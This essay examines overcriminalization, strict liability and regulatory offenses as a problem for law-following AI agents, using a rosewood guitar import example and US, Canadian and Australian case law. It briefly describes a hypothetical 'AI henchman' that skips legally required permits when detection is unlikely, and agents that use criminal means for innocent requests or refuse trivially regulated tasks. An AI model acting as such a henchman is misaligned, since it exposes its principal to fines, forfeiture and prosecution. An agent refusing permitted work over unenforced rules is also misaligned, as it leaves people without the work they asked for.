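# Overcriminalization, strict liability and regulatory offenses as a problem for AI agents that follow the law

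## Regulatory offenses and the idea of an AI that follows the law

A regulatory offense is a breach of a rule that governs an activity such as fishing, importing or building, and it is punishable whether or not the act is wrong in itself. Modern states have created thousands of these offenses. Critics of what they call overcriminalization argue that there are too many, or that they cover conduct that deserves no punishment. Legal scholars have proposed that developers build AI agents to refuse to break the law. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer for a person or organization, called its principal. Regulatory offenses matter for this proposal because an agent that buys, ships, books and files for people will deal with regulated activity every day, while its tasks will rarely involve crimes such as murder or robbery.

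Suppose a guitarist in Ohio asks an agent to buy a used guitar from a dealer in Lisbon and have it shipped home. The listing describes the fingerboard as rosewood. Under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, most finished rosewood instruments have crossed borders without a permit since 2019, but Brazilian rosewood has no such exemption and needs official documents. If the strip that holds the strings at the top of the neck is ivory, much tighter restrictions apply. Mother-of-pearl inlay is a wildlife product and may need a separate declaration. The Lacey Act, a United States statute against illegal trade in wildlife and plants, forbids importing wood harvested in breach of another country's law. Customs law governs the declared value and the duty, plant-health rules govern the wood of the crate, and sanctions law governs whether the buyer may pay this dealer. An agent could settle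 some of these points by reading. Others depend on the species of the wood, its age and where the tree grew, which the listing doesn't give.

### The act and the state of mind

Lawyers divide an offense into two parts. The *actus reus* is the conduct, circumstances and results that the offense forbids. With the guitar, the conduct is importing it, and the circumstances are that the wood comes from a protected species and arrived without a valid permit. The prosecution doesn't have to prove a result, because the act is complete at the border even if the sale harms no tree. The *mens rea* is the state of mind that the prosecution must prove to convict.

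Older statutes described that state of mind with many inconsistent terms, such as "malice" and "wantonly". The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, reduced them to four levels of culpability in its Model Penal Code of 1962. The Code is a template for legislatures and has no legal force of its own. Many states borrowed from it. Congress never enacted it, but federal judges often use its definitions. The four levels apply to the species of the wood as follows.

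- Purpose: the person consciously aims at the forbidden thing. A collector orders the guitar because he wants Brazilian rosewood.
- Knowledge: the person is aware that the fact exists, or practically certain that the result will follow. The buyer has read an invoice that names the species.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The buyer suspects from the guitar's age that the wood is Brazilian, and orders it without asking.
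- Negligence: the person fails to notice a risk of that kind when a reasonable person would have noticed it, and the lapse is a gross one.

A buyer who relied on a convincing forged certificate meets none of the Model Penal Code's four levels of culpability. He could be convicted only of a strict liability offense, which requires no proof of a culpable state of mind for at least one element. The Code also assigns a level to each element separately, so a single offense can require knowledge of one fact and no culpable state of mind about another.

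None of these levels ordinarily requires knowledge of the law. "Knowingly" importing protected wood usually means knowing what the wood is, so a buyer who has never heard of the permit rule can still import it knowingly. An agent can therefore go wrong by missing either the rule or the fact that makes it apply.

Courts also distinguish acts that are wrong in themselves (*mala in se*), such as assault and theft, from acts that are wrong because a legislature prohibited them (*mala prohibita*), such as driving on the left in a country that chose the right. The line is blurred, since a factory that dumps solvent into a river without a permit commits a regulatory offense and also poisons people. But the distinction affects how an agent could learn to behave lawfully. A system that has learned ordinary human morality has good reason to avoid fraud without looking up a statute, but it would still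 need to learn from the law which species of rosewood require a certificate.

### How a regulation becomes a crime

The permit rule for the guitar shows how legislators and officials together create a regulatory crime. In the Endangered Species Act of 1973, Congress made it unlawful to trade in specimens contrary to CITES and let the executive branch write regulations to enforce the Act. It also made knowingly violating those regulations a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison for the more important ones and up to six months for the rest.

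At that point the crime has a penalty, but the Fish and Wildlife Service still has to define most of its details. The Service drafts a rule, publishes the draft in the Federal Register, takes public comments, and issues a final version that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule lists the documents a shipment needs and what each must contain. A person who knowingly brings in the wood without the right certificate now commits a federal crime whose details Congress did not write. If the Service later drops an exemption, or the parties to CITES list another species, the scope of the crime changes without a vote in Congress.

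The Supreme Court accepted this division of labor in *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), a prosecution of herders who had grazed sheep on a California forest reserve without the permit that the Secretary of Agriculture required. The Court reasoned that Congress had made the violation a crime and fixed the penalty, and that the Secretary had only filled in details. One statute can therefore make it a crime to violate any of many regulations, which is part of why there is no agreed count of these crimes.

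Prison is only one possible consequence, and a rare one. In a criminal case, a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant risks a sentence and a record. Civil penalties are monetary, and the government can obtain them on a lower standard of proof. Under the Endangered Species Act, the maximum is $25,000, before adjustment for inflation, for a knowing violation and $500 for an ordinary person who broke the rule unknowingly. An agency can also take administrative measures itself, such as holding the shipment, refusing a permit or withdrawing a license. The civil and administrative categories overlap in the United States, where agencies impose many civil penalties on their own authority. Germany and some other countries keep a separate class of administrative offense outside the criminal law. The government can often confiscate the guitar as well, even from a buyer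 who did not know about the violation. An agent told to "commit no crimes" could therefore still expose its principal to a fine and the loss of the guitar.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes AI agents that are loyal to their principals within the bounds of the law. Such an agent refuses illegal orders and refuses to carry out lawful orders by illegal means. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which treats legal prohibitions only as risks to weigh. A henchman would avoid violations likely to hurt its principal through a lawsuit or scandal, but it would leave out the guitar's permit if customs officers seldom opened parcels of that size.

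Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few fixed rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have made that unnecessary, because they can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to find the applicable law, keep track of changes and consult human lawyers in hard cases. They have in mind agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, which the systems of early 2025 could not.

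The proposal gives most weight to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), and less to niche areas. It does not require perfect obedience to every law, and it leaves open the possibility that an agent may sometimes take an action that the agent itself judges may be illegal. According to the proposal, the case is strongest where agents exercise government power, because officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits. It is tentative about other settings. The guitar example is hard to place under these priorities because rules on rosewood are very niche, yet breaking them can be a federal crime.

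Regulation also weakens the argument for constraining AI by law rather than morality. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, base this argument on four advantages of law: democratically enacted law is more legitimate than a developer's moral views, it comes from a small set of authoritative texts, it is more precise, and courts can settle disputes about it. These advantages are strong for theft but weaker for regulation, which is spread across many agency rules, permits and treaty appendices and is less directly tied to a democratic vote. Precision is the exception, since a list of species is far more exact than most moral principles.

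An AI agent can "break" the law in its own right only if the law imposes duties on it, which it does not do today. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that legal systems address their commands to human beings, and that even companies and governments are regulated through the people who act for them. They propose treating AI agents as "legal actors", meaning that the law would attribute an agent's actions to the agent itself and impose duties on it without making it a legal person with rights. They argue that young children and comatose patients already have protected interests but few or no duties, and that an entity that can understand a rule and adjust its conduct could have duties without rights. They acknowledge that the historical example of duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model, and they wonder whether societies could withhold rights from such agents indefinitely.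 One objection is that software has no mental states and so cannot breach a duty defined by one. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that this premise is contestable and that courts could look for functional equivalents of mental states.

Until a legislature adopts something like this, responsibility falls on people and companies. O'Keefe and colleagues note in their workshop report that if an agent behaves illegally and causes harm, the injured party can often sue the principal in tort. Some scholars would extend to AI the doctrine that makes employers answer for their employees' torts. O'Keefe and colleagues also describe doubts about relying on lawsuits. An agent may behave much worse than its principal, for instance by using criminal means to satisfy an innocent request, and it would then be unjust to hold the principal fully responsible. Insurance may also weaken the incentive that liability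 creates. In cybersecurity, a comparable field, insurers do not seem to have improved security practices.

Tort law is poorly suited to regulatory offenses because many of them injure nobody in particular. No plaintiff will sue over a missing rosewood certificate. The government would proceed against the importer, and if the offense requires knowledge, it would have to prove that a person or company knew the relevant facts. If the name of the species appeared only in an invoice that the agent processed and no person read, it is unclear whether anyone counts as having known it. If the offense does not require knowledge, the guitarist is liable regardless.

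### What developers tell their models

Developers have begun to include compliance with the law in the documents that describe how their models should behave, but the wording is general and has changed between editions. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a flat ban from the February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec: models "must not engage in illegal activity", including "directly taking illegal actions". By October 2025 OpenAI (2025) had softened the section. The assistant "should operate within applicable legal constraints", which may depend on where the developer and the user are, and most of the remaining text was about telling users when local law had forced a change to an answer. The rule was also at the second of five levels of authority. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, only the top level, Root, is for rules that no one can override in any conversation.

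The 2025 edition illustrated improper requests with a forged doctor's signature on an insurance claim and tips for getting away with shoplifting, both of which a reader recognizes as wrong without consulting a statute. OpenAI's more useful guidance for an agent buying the guitar was to act only within a scope agreed with the user, prefer reversible steps, and keep side effects small. An agent that followed this advice would ask before paying the dealer, but it would not necessarily ask what the fingerboard was made of.

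OpenAI published a reorganized Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator thezvi, compares it with the previous edition. The stated purpose of Root-level rules now emphasizes "violating applicable laws" and exposing private information more, and physical harm less, a change he considers bad. He also found that a new instruction tells models not to get around prohibitions by delegating or acting indirectly, and that the principle on side effects moved from Root to a level that users can override. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI concedes its current models do not yet fully reflect the document.

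Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution. The 2023 version consisted of short principles, including an instruction for the model, Claude, to choose the response least associated with "any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". In January 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a much longer text that relies more on character and judgment than on rules. In the new text, the rule of law is one of many values for Claude to weigh, and attention to relevant laws is part of the conduct expected of a good professional. This approach is closer to a conscientious employee's view of regulation than to a flat ban on illegality, and it leaves much to Claude's sense of proportion.

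Phrases such as "applicable laws" cover both fraud and a missing import form, and a model can follow them only if it can tell which laws apply. Whether it can is an open question that depends on public access to the texts and on how accurately AI systems search them. An agent that finds the right rule may still be wrong about the wood. A natural design is a belief-based legality threshold, under which the agent refuses an act once its estimated probability that the act is illegal reaches a set level, but strict liability depends on what the wood is, regardless of what anyone believed. Participants in the Cambridge workshop also compared automated compliance to perfect enforcement, which people resent even for laws they support, and O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that for many laws an agent should probably not obey perfectly. How strictly it should obey depends on how often people and firms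 break these rules now, and on how much useful work an agent would have to refuse if it never broke them.

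## What overcriminalization means and how many crimes there are

"Overcriminalization" is a complaint as well as a description, and critics use the word for different things. Cass's *Overcriminalization* compares the word to "tax loophole", which often just means a deduction the speaker dislikes. Critics of regulatory offenses make three separate claims: there are too many offenses, they reach conduct that doesn't deserve punishment, and officials have too much choice over whom to charge.

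US Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch and his former clerk Janie Nitze present the claim about the number of crimes to a general audience in their book *Over Ruled* (2024). Gorsuch had already said from the bench that "we live in a world in which everything has been criminalized", and *Count the Code* (Canaparo, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2022) quotes him in support of its own count. The objection is partly practical, because people cannot obey a rule they have no realistic chance of learning.

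The claim about undeserved punishment comes mainly from Douglas Husak, a philosopher of law. In *Overcriminalization* (2008), he argues that the state may punish only wrongful conduct, and that supporters of an offense carry the burden of justifying it. The law professor Erik Luna makes a similar complaint from libertarian principles. An offense could fail Husak's test even if there were few crimes and everyone knew them.

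William Stuntz, also a law professor, worried most about the power of officials. Klein and Grobey (2012), in *Debunking Claims of Over-Federalization of Criminal Law*, summarize his view that the growing federal code lets agents and prosecutors charge almost anyone. One vague statute can have this effect as easily as many narrow ones, so repealing obscure offenses would not necessarily reduce prosecutors' power.

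In her testimony to a House task force, *Statement of Rachel E. Barkow*, Barkow (2013) mentions two further meanings of overcriminalization, which are too many people in prison and too much federal interference in matters that the states already handle. She thinks regulatory crimes contribute little to either problem, because they account for very few prisoners and because complex rules about interstate commerce are a natural subject for federal law.

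### Counting federal crimes

Only the claim about the number of crimes can be checked by counting, and crimes are difficult to count. Congress has scattered them throughout the U.S. Code, the collection of its permanent statutes, instead of keeping them in the title called "Crimes and Criminal Procedure". It is sometimes unclear whether a section creates a crime or a civil penalty. One section can also create several crimes. For example, a single paragraph on aircraft sabotage lists eight.

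In the early 1980s, Justice Department officials went through the U.S. Code, then 23,000 pages long, by hand and counted about 3,000 crimes. According to *Revisiting the Explosive Growth of Federal Crimes*, a 2008 Heritage Foundation study by the law professor John Baker, the figure covers laws enacted through early 1983. When a section banned several acts, the officials counted traditional crimes such as theft and burglary separately, but treated any other list of banned acts as one crime. This rule gives low totals for regulatory crimes, because a section that forbids a dozen ways of mishandling waste would count as one.

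In 1998, the American Bar Association did not have the resources to repeat this work, so it searched a legal database for variations on "fine" and "imprison" and found 1,020 sections and subsections. That total is lower than the Justice Department's 3,000 because the association counted provisions rather than crimes. *Measuring the Explosive Growth of Federal Crime Legislation* then added the sections Congress had passed since, applied a modified version of the Justice Department's rule, and estimated that the Code held over 4,000 crimes. Baker's 2008 update raised the estimate to at least 4,450.

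Canaparo and colleagues automated the search so that they could easily rerun it on every edition of the Code. They worked at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center. Single words were poor indicators of a crime. Of 100 sampled sections containing a form of "fine", only 28 created a crime, and others concerned civil fines or fine art. For "violate", only seven of 100 did. The team then tried longer phrases, such as "shall be guilty of" and "imprisoned not more than", and settled on twelve. In the final test, 98 of 100 sampled sections with one of the phrases created a crime, and none of 100 sections without one did.

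Using the twelve phrases, the team found 1,510 sections that created at least one crime for 2019 and 1,111 for 1994. To estimate the number of crimes, the team took random samples of these sections and counted the crimes by hand, using Baker's rule. The average was about three crimes per section in the criminal title and about four elsewhere. Multiplying these averages by the number of sections gave an estimate of 5,199 crimes in 2019, up from 3,825 in 1994.

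The count of sections is the better of the two results, but its accuracy is less certain than the tests suggest. An earlier test with ten of the phrases also found no crimes in 100 sections that lacked them. Finding no crimes in 200 sections is still statistically compatible with a miss rate of about 1.5 percent, which would mean some 700 missed sections, because the Code has over 48,000.

The growth was also uneven. Of the 399 sections added between 1994 and 2019, 231 date from the first two years, near the end of a period when both parties wanted to look tough on crime. Canaparo and colleagues compare their total with Baker's for 2007 and calculate growth of about 25 sections a year since then, but Baker used a different counting method. With their own method, they count 1,413 sections for 2007, which implies growth of about nine a year.

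Britain has had a similar debate. In a 2010 consultation paper on regulatory crime, the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, said that more than 3,000 offenses had been created since 1997. The figure counts only new offenses, so it can't be compared with the American totals, but it suggests that the number of offenses is growing outside the United States too.

None of the American counts above includes regulations. McLaughlin ran the same search on the Code of Federal Regulations and reported the results in *Quantifying Overcriminalization in Federal Law*, his 2024 testimony to a House subcommittee. He found the phrases 719 times in the 2023 edition and 320 times in the 1970 edition. Assuming three to four crimes per occurrence, as in the statutes, he estimated 2,157 to 2,876 regulatory crimes, and 7,000 to 8,000 federal crimes altogether.

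This estimate is probably far too low if every regulation that a person can be prosecuted for breaking counts as a regulatory crime. The penalty is often in the statute, as it is for the guitar's permit rules, so the search could easily miss a regulation that does not itself mention fines or prison.

A 2025 executive order required agencies to list their criminal regulatory offenses. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026) lists 62, but the department mainly enforces statutes and writes few regulations. Nobody seems to have published a total for the whole government.

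### The figure of 300,000 regulatory crimes

The most often quoted number of regulatory crimes is 300,000. Larkin and Seibler (2017), in *Taking Stock of Federal Regulatory Crimes*, trace it in an endnote to Coffee (1991), *Does "Unlawful" Mean "Criminal"?*, a law review article about the fading line between crimes and civil wrongs. Coffee was citing remarks by Stanley Arkin, a practicing criminal lawyer.

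The figure of 300,000 gained authority as people repeated it. In their main text, Larkin and Seibler present it as the result of one of several groups that "tried" to count in the 1990s. Baker (2013) credited the estimate to Coffee and left out Arkin. Richard Thornburgh, a former attorney general, told a House subcommittee in 2009 that more than 300,000 regulations could trigger criminal sanctions. An opening statement at a hearing of the House Judiciary Committee (2013) compared "as many as 300,000" with 4,500 criminal statutes and gave the ratio as 67 to one. Barkow, who testified the same day, more cautiously attributed the number to "some estimates".

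The figure is best treated as a lawyer's guess. Neither Larkin and Seibler nor Barkow gives a method for it, and it has stayed the same since 1991 while the regulations have grown. It is not absurd, because the Code of Federal Regulations has more than 175,000 pages, and someone who counted each separate requirement might well find two criminally enforceable ones per page. But it is more than a hundred times McLaughlin's estimate, so nobody knows even roughly how many regulatory crimes there are.

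The 2025 executive order may contain an error. It describes the Code of Federal Regulations as having "over 48,000 sections", but Canaparo and colleagues give almost exactly that number for the U.S. Code, a different body of law.

### "Three felonies a day"

Another popular claim, that the average American unknowingly commits three felonies a day, comes from the title of a 2009 book by Harvey Silverglate, a criminal defense and civil liberties lawyer. The economist David Henderson, writing on Econlib in 2019, admired the book but reported that he had looked at every page and found nothing to support the title. He guessed three felonies a month, also without data. One of his readers pointed out that Silverglate's introduction is more careful than the publisher's description. In it, Silverglate calls it "only a slight exaggeration" to say that an average busy professional has probably committed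 several federal crimes in a day.

The book's evidence consists of prosecutions. *Three Felonies a Day*, a short notice of the book in the Princeton Alumni Weekly, mentions the prosecutions of Martha Stewart and Enron chairman Kenneth Lay, and says the book argues that prosecutors stretch federal statutes beyond their wording. These fraud and obstruction of justice cases involve famous people, so they support Stuntz's worry about discretion much better than any claim about how often ordinary people break the law.

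FindLaw concludes that no rigorous study has shown that the average person commits three felonies a day. Such a study would be hard to do because a researcher would have to record what a sample of people did all day, compare it with thousands of offenses, and establish what each person knew at the time, since most felonies require some guilty state of mind. Even with a complete record, lawyers would disagree about whether conduct was a crime under the vaguest statutes.

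### Whether the unused crimes matter

Klein and Grobey accept that the federal code has grown greatly but deny that this has done much harm. They looked at prosecutions instead of statutes. In 2011, about 80 percent of federal defendants faced charges in one of four categories: drugs, immigration, fraud and weapons. Most drug and immigration cases relied on decades-old statutes. Critics often cite the federal offense of misusing the image of Smokey Bear, the Forest Service's mascot, but Klein and Grobey found no prosecutions or investigations under it.

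They also found that federal courts have accounted for around 5 percent of all felony convictions in the country since at least 1992, and state courts for the rest. Blondel, in *The Structure of Criminal Federalism*, describes federal enforcement as "tiny and virtually static for a century". The 5 percent figure is weak evidence about regulatory offenses, however, because it excludes misdemeanors, and many regulatory crimes are misdemeanors, including the guitar's missing permit. It also doesn't show how many regulatory cases the states bring.

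Klein and Grobey report that defendants charged with federal regulatory offenses fell from 7 percent of all federal defendants in 1980 to 2 percent around 2011. Part of that fall reflects a surge in drug and immigration cases, but they report that the number of regulatory prosecutions also declined. Barkow found that regulatory crimes belonged mostly to a miscellaneous category that made up 0.8 percent of federal prisoners in 2013. TRAC's *Government Regulatory Prosecutions for March 2026*, based on Justice Department records, counted 219 new regulatory prosecutions that month. That was more than double the month before, so one month is weak evidence of a trend, but both counts are small for a country with millions of businesses.

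Klein and Grobey add that the Supreme Court has often read a mental element into statutes that did not mention one, and has narrowed vague offenses such as mail fraud. They conclude that there are "few if any unwitting individuals wrongly imprisoned". This conclusion covers only imprisonment, so it leaves out people who pay a fine, forfeit property or accept a minor conviction after an honest mistake.

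Low numbers of prosecutions are a good answer to the fear that everyone is about to be arrested, but a weaker answer to Stuntz, because even an offense that prosecutors rarely use gives them an extra option. Baker argued that a longer list of possible charges also discourages defendants from going to trial, since a jury will usually convict them of something. In 2010, 97.4 percent of federal convictions came from guilty pleas. Klein and Grobey attribute this to federal prosecutors' ability to leave weak cases to the states and to federal sentencing that rewards people who plead guilty. They also cite evidence that prosecutors choose cases for sensible reasons, such as the size of a loss or the defendant's record.

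O'Sullivan responded directly in *The Federal Criminal "Code": Return of Overfederalization*, calling the code "a disgrace". She had argued in earlier work that its vagueness and redundancy give prosecutors power they should not have in a decent system. Samuel Buell, another law professor, has defended some breadth in federal criminal law as desirable. The two sides disagree less about the caseload than about whether citizens should have to rely on prosecutors' restraint.

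### Which claims apply to an AI agent

Critics and defenders of the criminal code were arguing about people, and some of their premises change when an AI agent does the work. The clearest change concerns undeserved punishment, because a convicted person can lose liberty, reputation, employment and some constitutional rights, and an agent has none of these. It is therefore not cruel to program software to follow a rule, even if enforcing that rule against an honest importer would be.

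But the punishment still falls on the principal. A guitarist who never saw the listing is arguably less blameworthy than an importer who handled the purchase himself, so delegation can widen the gap between guilt and punishment.

Offenses that don't deserve to be crimes also make it harder to design an agent. Coffee argues that people obey criminal law largely because they regard its norms as legitimate, and that it is a system of moral education which forbids conduct, whereas tort law puts a price on it. People are supposed to be able to tell from the criminal label which rules matter most. But Larkin and Seibler mention that it is a federal crime to sell "spaghetti sauce with meat" that is less than 6 percent meat. An agent that gave every crime the same weight would treat selling that sauce as seriously as fraud, so it needs some guide other than the criminal label to how serious a rule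 is.

The argument about notice weakens more for a machine. McLaughlin estimates that reading all federal regulations would take a person about three years of full-time work, and Larkin and Seibler doubt that publishing a complete list would be enough, because no one could remember it. Neither obstacle would stop a machine. The Justice Department also complains that large corporations can hire teams of lawyers and small businesses cannot, an inequality that cheap legal search could reduce.

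An agent that had read every law would still face three problems. First, it has to recognize which rules apply, and Canaparo and colleagues were surprised to find that Congress uses no standard language even to say that something is a crime. Second, some statutes are so vague that even a perfect reader would not know what they forbid. Third, fair warning is owed to the person who faces punishment, and the guitarist gets no warning from a rule the agent has read unless the agent tells him about it.

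Warning the principal that his conduct may be illegal gives him a real chance to comply, but it also takes away the excuse of ignorance. Barkow observes that someone who would have broken an obscure rule innocently becomes blameworthy if he knows that the conduct is or may be illegal and goes ahead. The Justice Department's policy for regulatory prosecutions now includes evidence of a defendant's awareness among the factors that prosecutors consider. If the agent writes "this wood may need a permit", that message could become such evidence.

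The argument about discretion still holds almost entirely, because prosecutors can still choose which principals to charge. An agent that complied carefully would give them fewer violations to choose from. It could do much less about vague statutes, where the prosecutor's interpretation decides whether there is a case. Its records of searches, messages and payments would also make any case easier to build.

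Klein and Grobey's reply, on the other hand, is weaker for AI agents. They could dismiss silly offenses because prosecutors ignore them and people can too. An agent that treats every prohibition as binding would not ignore them. If asked to put Smokey Bear on a T-shirt for sale, it would refuse until someone obtained permission, even though Klein and Grobey could find no prosecution under the law that requires it.

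## Strict liability and what it does and does not require

Strict liability lets prosecutors win without proving that anyone knew, or should have known, the fact that made the act illegal, so an agent that knows every rule can still break one. Pierce Fisheries, a Nova Scotia lobster dealer, knew that it had more than 60,000 pounds of lobster on its premises, but not that some were below the legal size. In *R. v. Pierce Fisheries Ltd* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada held that prosecutors did not have to prove that the company knew about the undersized lobsters.

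Prosecutors must still prove the act itself beyond a reasonable doubt, and possession usually requires knowing that one has the thing. If a friend hid an undersized fish in an angler's cooler, the angler would usually have a defense, even where strict liability applies to the fish's length.

### One undersized fish

Suppose a regulation makes it an offense to possess a bass shorter than 14 inches, and four anglers each keep a 13-inch bass. One knows both the fish's length and the rule, one knows only the length, one knows only the rule, and one knows neither. The table gives the result under four standards for the element of length.

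| What the angler knows | Purpose | Knowledge | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and rule | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Length only | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Rule only | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty if careless | Guilty |
| Neither | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty if careless | Guilty |

Requiring purpose gives the same results as requiring knowledge because the length of the fish is a circumstance. Under the Model Penal Code, a person acts purposely toward a circumstance if he is aware of it, so an angler who knew the fish was too short has no defense that he wished it were longer. Under negligence, the outcome depends on how the angler checked the length. He was not careless if he relied on a misprinted ruler. He may have been if he guessed, although the Code requires a gross lapse. The case is harder when the angler knew neither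 the length nor the rule. He had no reason to measure only because he didn't know the rule, and a court would probably not let his ignorance of the rule excuse his ignorance of the length.

Whether a person knew the rule makes no difference under any of the four standards, because a separate doctrine holds that ignorance of the law is no excuse. Australia's federal criminal code includes a version of this doctrine specifically for regulations. According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 9.4 Criminal Code Act 1995*, a person can commit an offense created by subordinate legislation without knowing it exists.

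Strict liability concerns ignorance of facts instead. An agent with perfect legal research would move its principal from the last row of the table to the third, but he would still be guilty under strict liability. A legislature can also make knowledge of the rule part of the offense. Only the first angler would then be guilty. American courts have occasionally read this requirement into a statute.

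### How American courts decide which offenses are strict

The leading early case is *United States v. Balint et al* (1922), in which sellers of opium and coca products were charged with not using the official order form. The indictment did not allege that they knew what the drugs were. Chief Justice Taft held that it didn't need to, because Congress wanted every dealer to find out "at his peril" whether the law covered his goods. Taft wrote that Congress had weighed the injustice to an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers, and chosen to protect the buyers. The Court also rejected the argument that punishing someone who is ignorant of the facts violates due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure and treatment.

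Thirty years later, in *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the US Supreme Court limited this reasoning. Joseph Morissette, a scrap dealer, took rusting practice-bomb casings from an Air Force range in Michigan and sold them for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, but the trial judge would not let the jury consider this. The Court reversed his conviction and held that a crime inherited from the common law, such as theft, requires conscious wrongdoing even if the statute doesn't mention intent. It distinguished such crimes from "public welfare offenses", which are breaches of rules on matters such as food, drugs, traffic and building safety. The Court noted that penalties for these offenses were commonly small and that conviction did little damage to a person's reputation.

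*Lambert v. California* (1957) is a rare exception to the rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. A Los Angeles ordinance required convicted felons to register with the city, and Virginia Lambert had lived there for years without doing so. The Court held that the city could not punish her without proof that she knew or probably knew of the duty. She had only lived in the city, which would not prompt a person to ask about registration. Courts have rarely extended the decision, so it offers little help to someone who actively imports, builds or sells.

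In *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971), a company shipped acid without the required description on the shipping papers. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly" violated the regulation. The Court held that the government had to prove the company knew it was shipping acid, but not that it knew the regulation existed, because anyone who handles dangerous materials should expect rules about them. It added that a shipper who honestly thought the acid was distilled water would not be guilty. The case is therefore about ignorance of the law, although people often cite it alongside strict liability cases.

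Food stamps do not carry the same warning. In *Liparota v. United States* (1985), the co-owner of a Chicago sandwich shop bought stamps from an undercover agent for less than their face value. The Court required proof that he knew his conduct was unauthorized or illegal, because the food stamp rules were so detailed that a person could break them while doing something that seemed innocent. Under this standard, only the first angler in the fish example is guilty.

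*Staples v. United States* (1994) concerned a rifle with altered parts that allowed automatic fire. Possessing an unregistered machine gun carried up to ten years in prison, and the statute's text included no knowledge requirement. The defendant, Harold Staples, said the rifle had never fired automatically for him. The Court required proof that he knew the rifle could fire automatically, because many Americans lawfully own guns and the penalty was severe. The opinion did not overrule *Balint*, even though the drug sellers in that case had faced up to five years in prison.

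The two most recent leading cases concern facts that depend partly on law. Hamid Rehaif, a foreign student, fired guns at a shooting range after his university had dismissed him and he had lost his lawful immigration status. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew of the status that barred him from having a gun. *Ruan v. United States* (2022) involved doctors who prescribed opioids, which federal law forbids distributing "except as authorized". The Court held that once a doctor produces evidence of authorization, the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the doctor knowingly or intentionally acted without it. Many regulatory offenses also forbid an act done without permission, but it is not clear how far the ruling extends to minor ones.

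These cases support a presumption of mens rea, under which courts assume that a legislature meant to require a guilty mind even when a criminal statute does not mention one. Hopwood (2022) describes it as covering each element that separates criminal from innocent conduct. He would combine it with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve serious doubts about a statute in the defendant's favor. He traces both doctrines to due process, but *Balint* makes it hard to treat the presumption as a constitutional limit. In practice, a legislature can usually impose strict liability if it clearly chooses to.

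Public welfare offenses remain the main exception to the presumption of mens rea. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* describes strict liability as a limited category that generally involves harmful things, such as explosives and toxic substances, whose dangers give people reason to expect regulation. Courts have no formula for identifying these offenses. In a firearms case, the Court of Appeals of Washington (2021) did not treat the statute's silence on mental state as decisive. It also considered the common-law background and whether the offense was a public welfare offense. The Heritage Foundation's *The Supreme Court on Mens Rea* welcomes the revival of the presumption but concedes that the Court has not applied it to every statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Review* lists two 2025 decisions under the scope of criminal statutes.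 They concerned wire fraud and false statements on loan applications, so neither changed the law on strict liability.

### Executives who delegate

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can be guilty of a company's public welfare offense without taking part in it or knowing about it. The doctrine began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label, and some of its shipments were misbranded or adulterated. The jury convicted him but not the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction 5–4, reasoning that Congress had preferred to put the risk on people who could inform themselves rather than on consumers who could not.

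In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court applied this rule to an executive of a large organization. Inspectors had found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse owned by Acme Markets, a supermarket chain. Its president, John Park, said he had given the problem to subordinates he trusted, but the Court upheld his conviction and fines totaling $250. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. An executive can argue in defense that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Delegating the work to reliable people is not enough, and a court would have little reason to be more lenient toward an executive who delegated it to software.

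### Reasonable care in Canada, Australia and England

Canadian courts give the careful defendant a general defense. The city of Sault Ste. Marie had hired a contractor to dispose of its garbage. The contractor buried freshwater springs under fill and piled refuse to within twenty feet of a creek, which it polluted. Prosecutors charged the city as well, and four lower courts disagreed about what they had to prove. In *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), the Supreme Court of Canada used the case to divide offenses into three categories:

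- True crimes, for which prosecutors must prove intent, knowledge or recklessness.
- Strict liability offenses, for which they need prove only the act, but the accused escapes conviction by proving that he took all reasonable care.
- Absolute liability offenses, for which reasonable care is no defense.

Regulatory offenses belong to the strict category unless the legislature clearly chose another. "Strict" is therefore a milder term in Canada than in the United States, where it often describes what Canadians call absolute liability. The accused must prove on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, that he took reasonable care. An employer must show that it set up a proper system to prevent the offense and took reasonable steps to make it work. The court ordered a new trial because nobody had considered whether the city had done this. It also reinterpreted the lobster case,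 concluding that Pierce Fisheries could have defended itself by showing that it had done everything possible to find the undersized lobsters.

Australia's federal code starts from the opposite presumption. If a law is silent on fault, prosecutors must prove it. The Attorney-General's Department explains in *6.1 Strict liability* that liability is strict only where the law expressly says so, for the whole offense or for one element. Where liability is strict, the defendant has a defense of reasonable mistake of fact. Once he produces some evidence of a mistake, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he made no mistake or that it was unreasonable. This burden is lighter for the defendant than Canada's.

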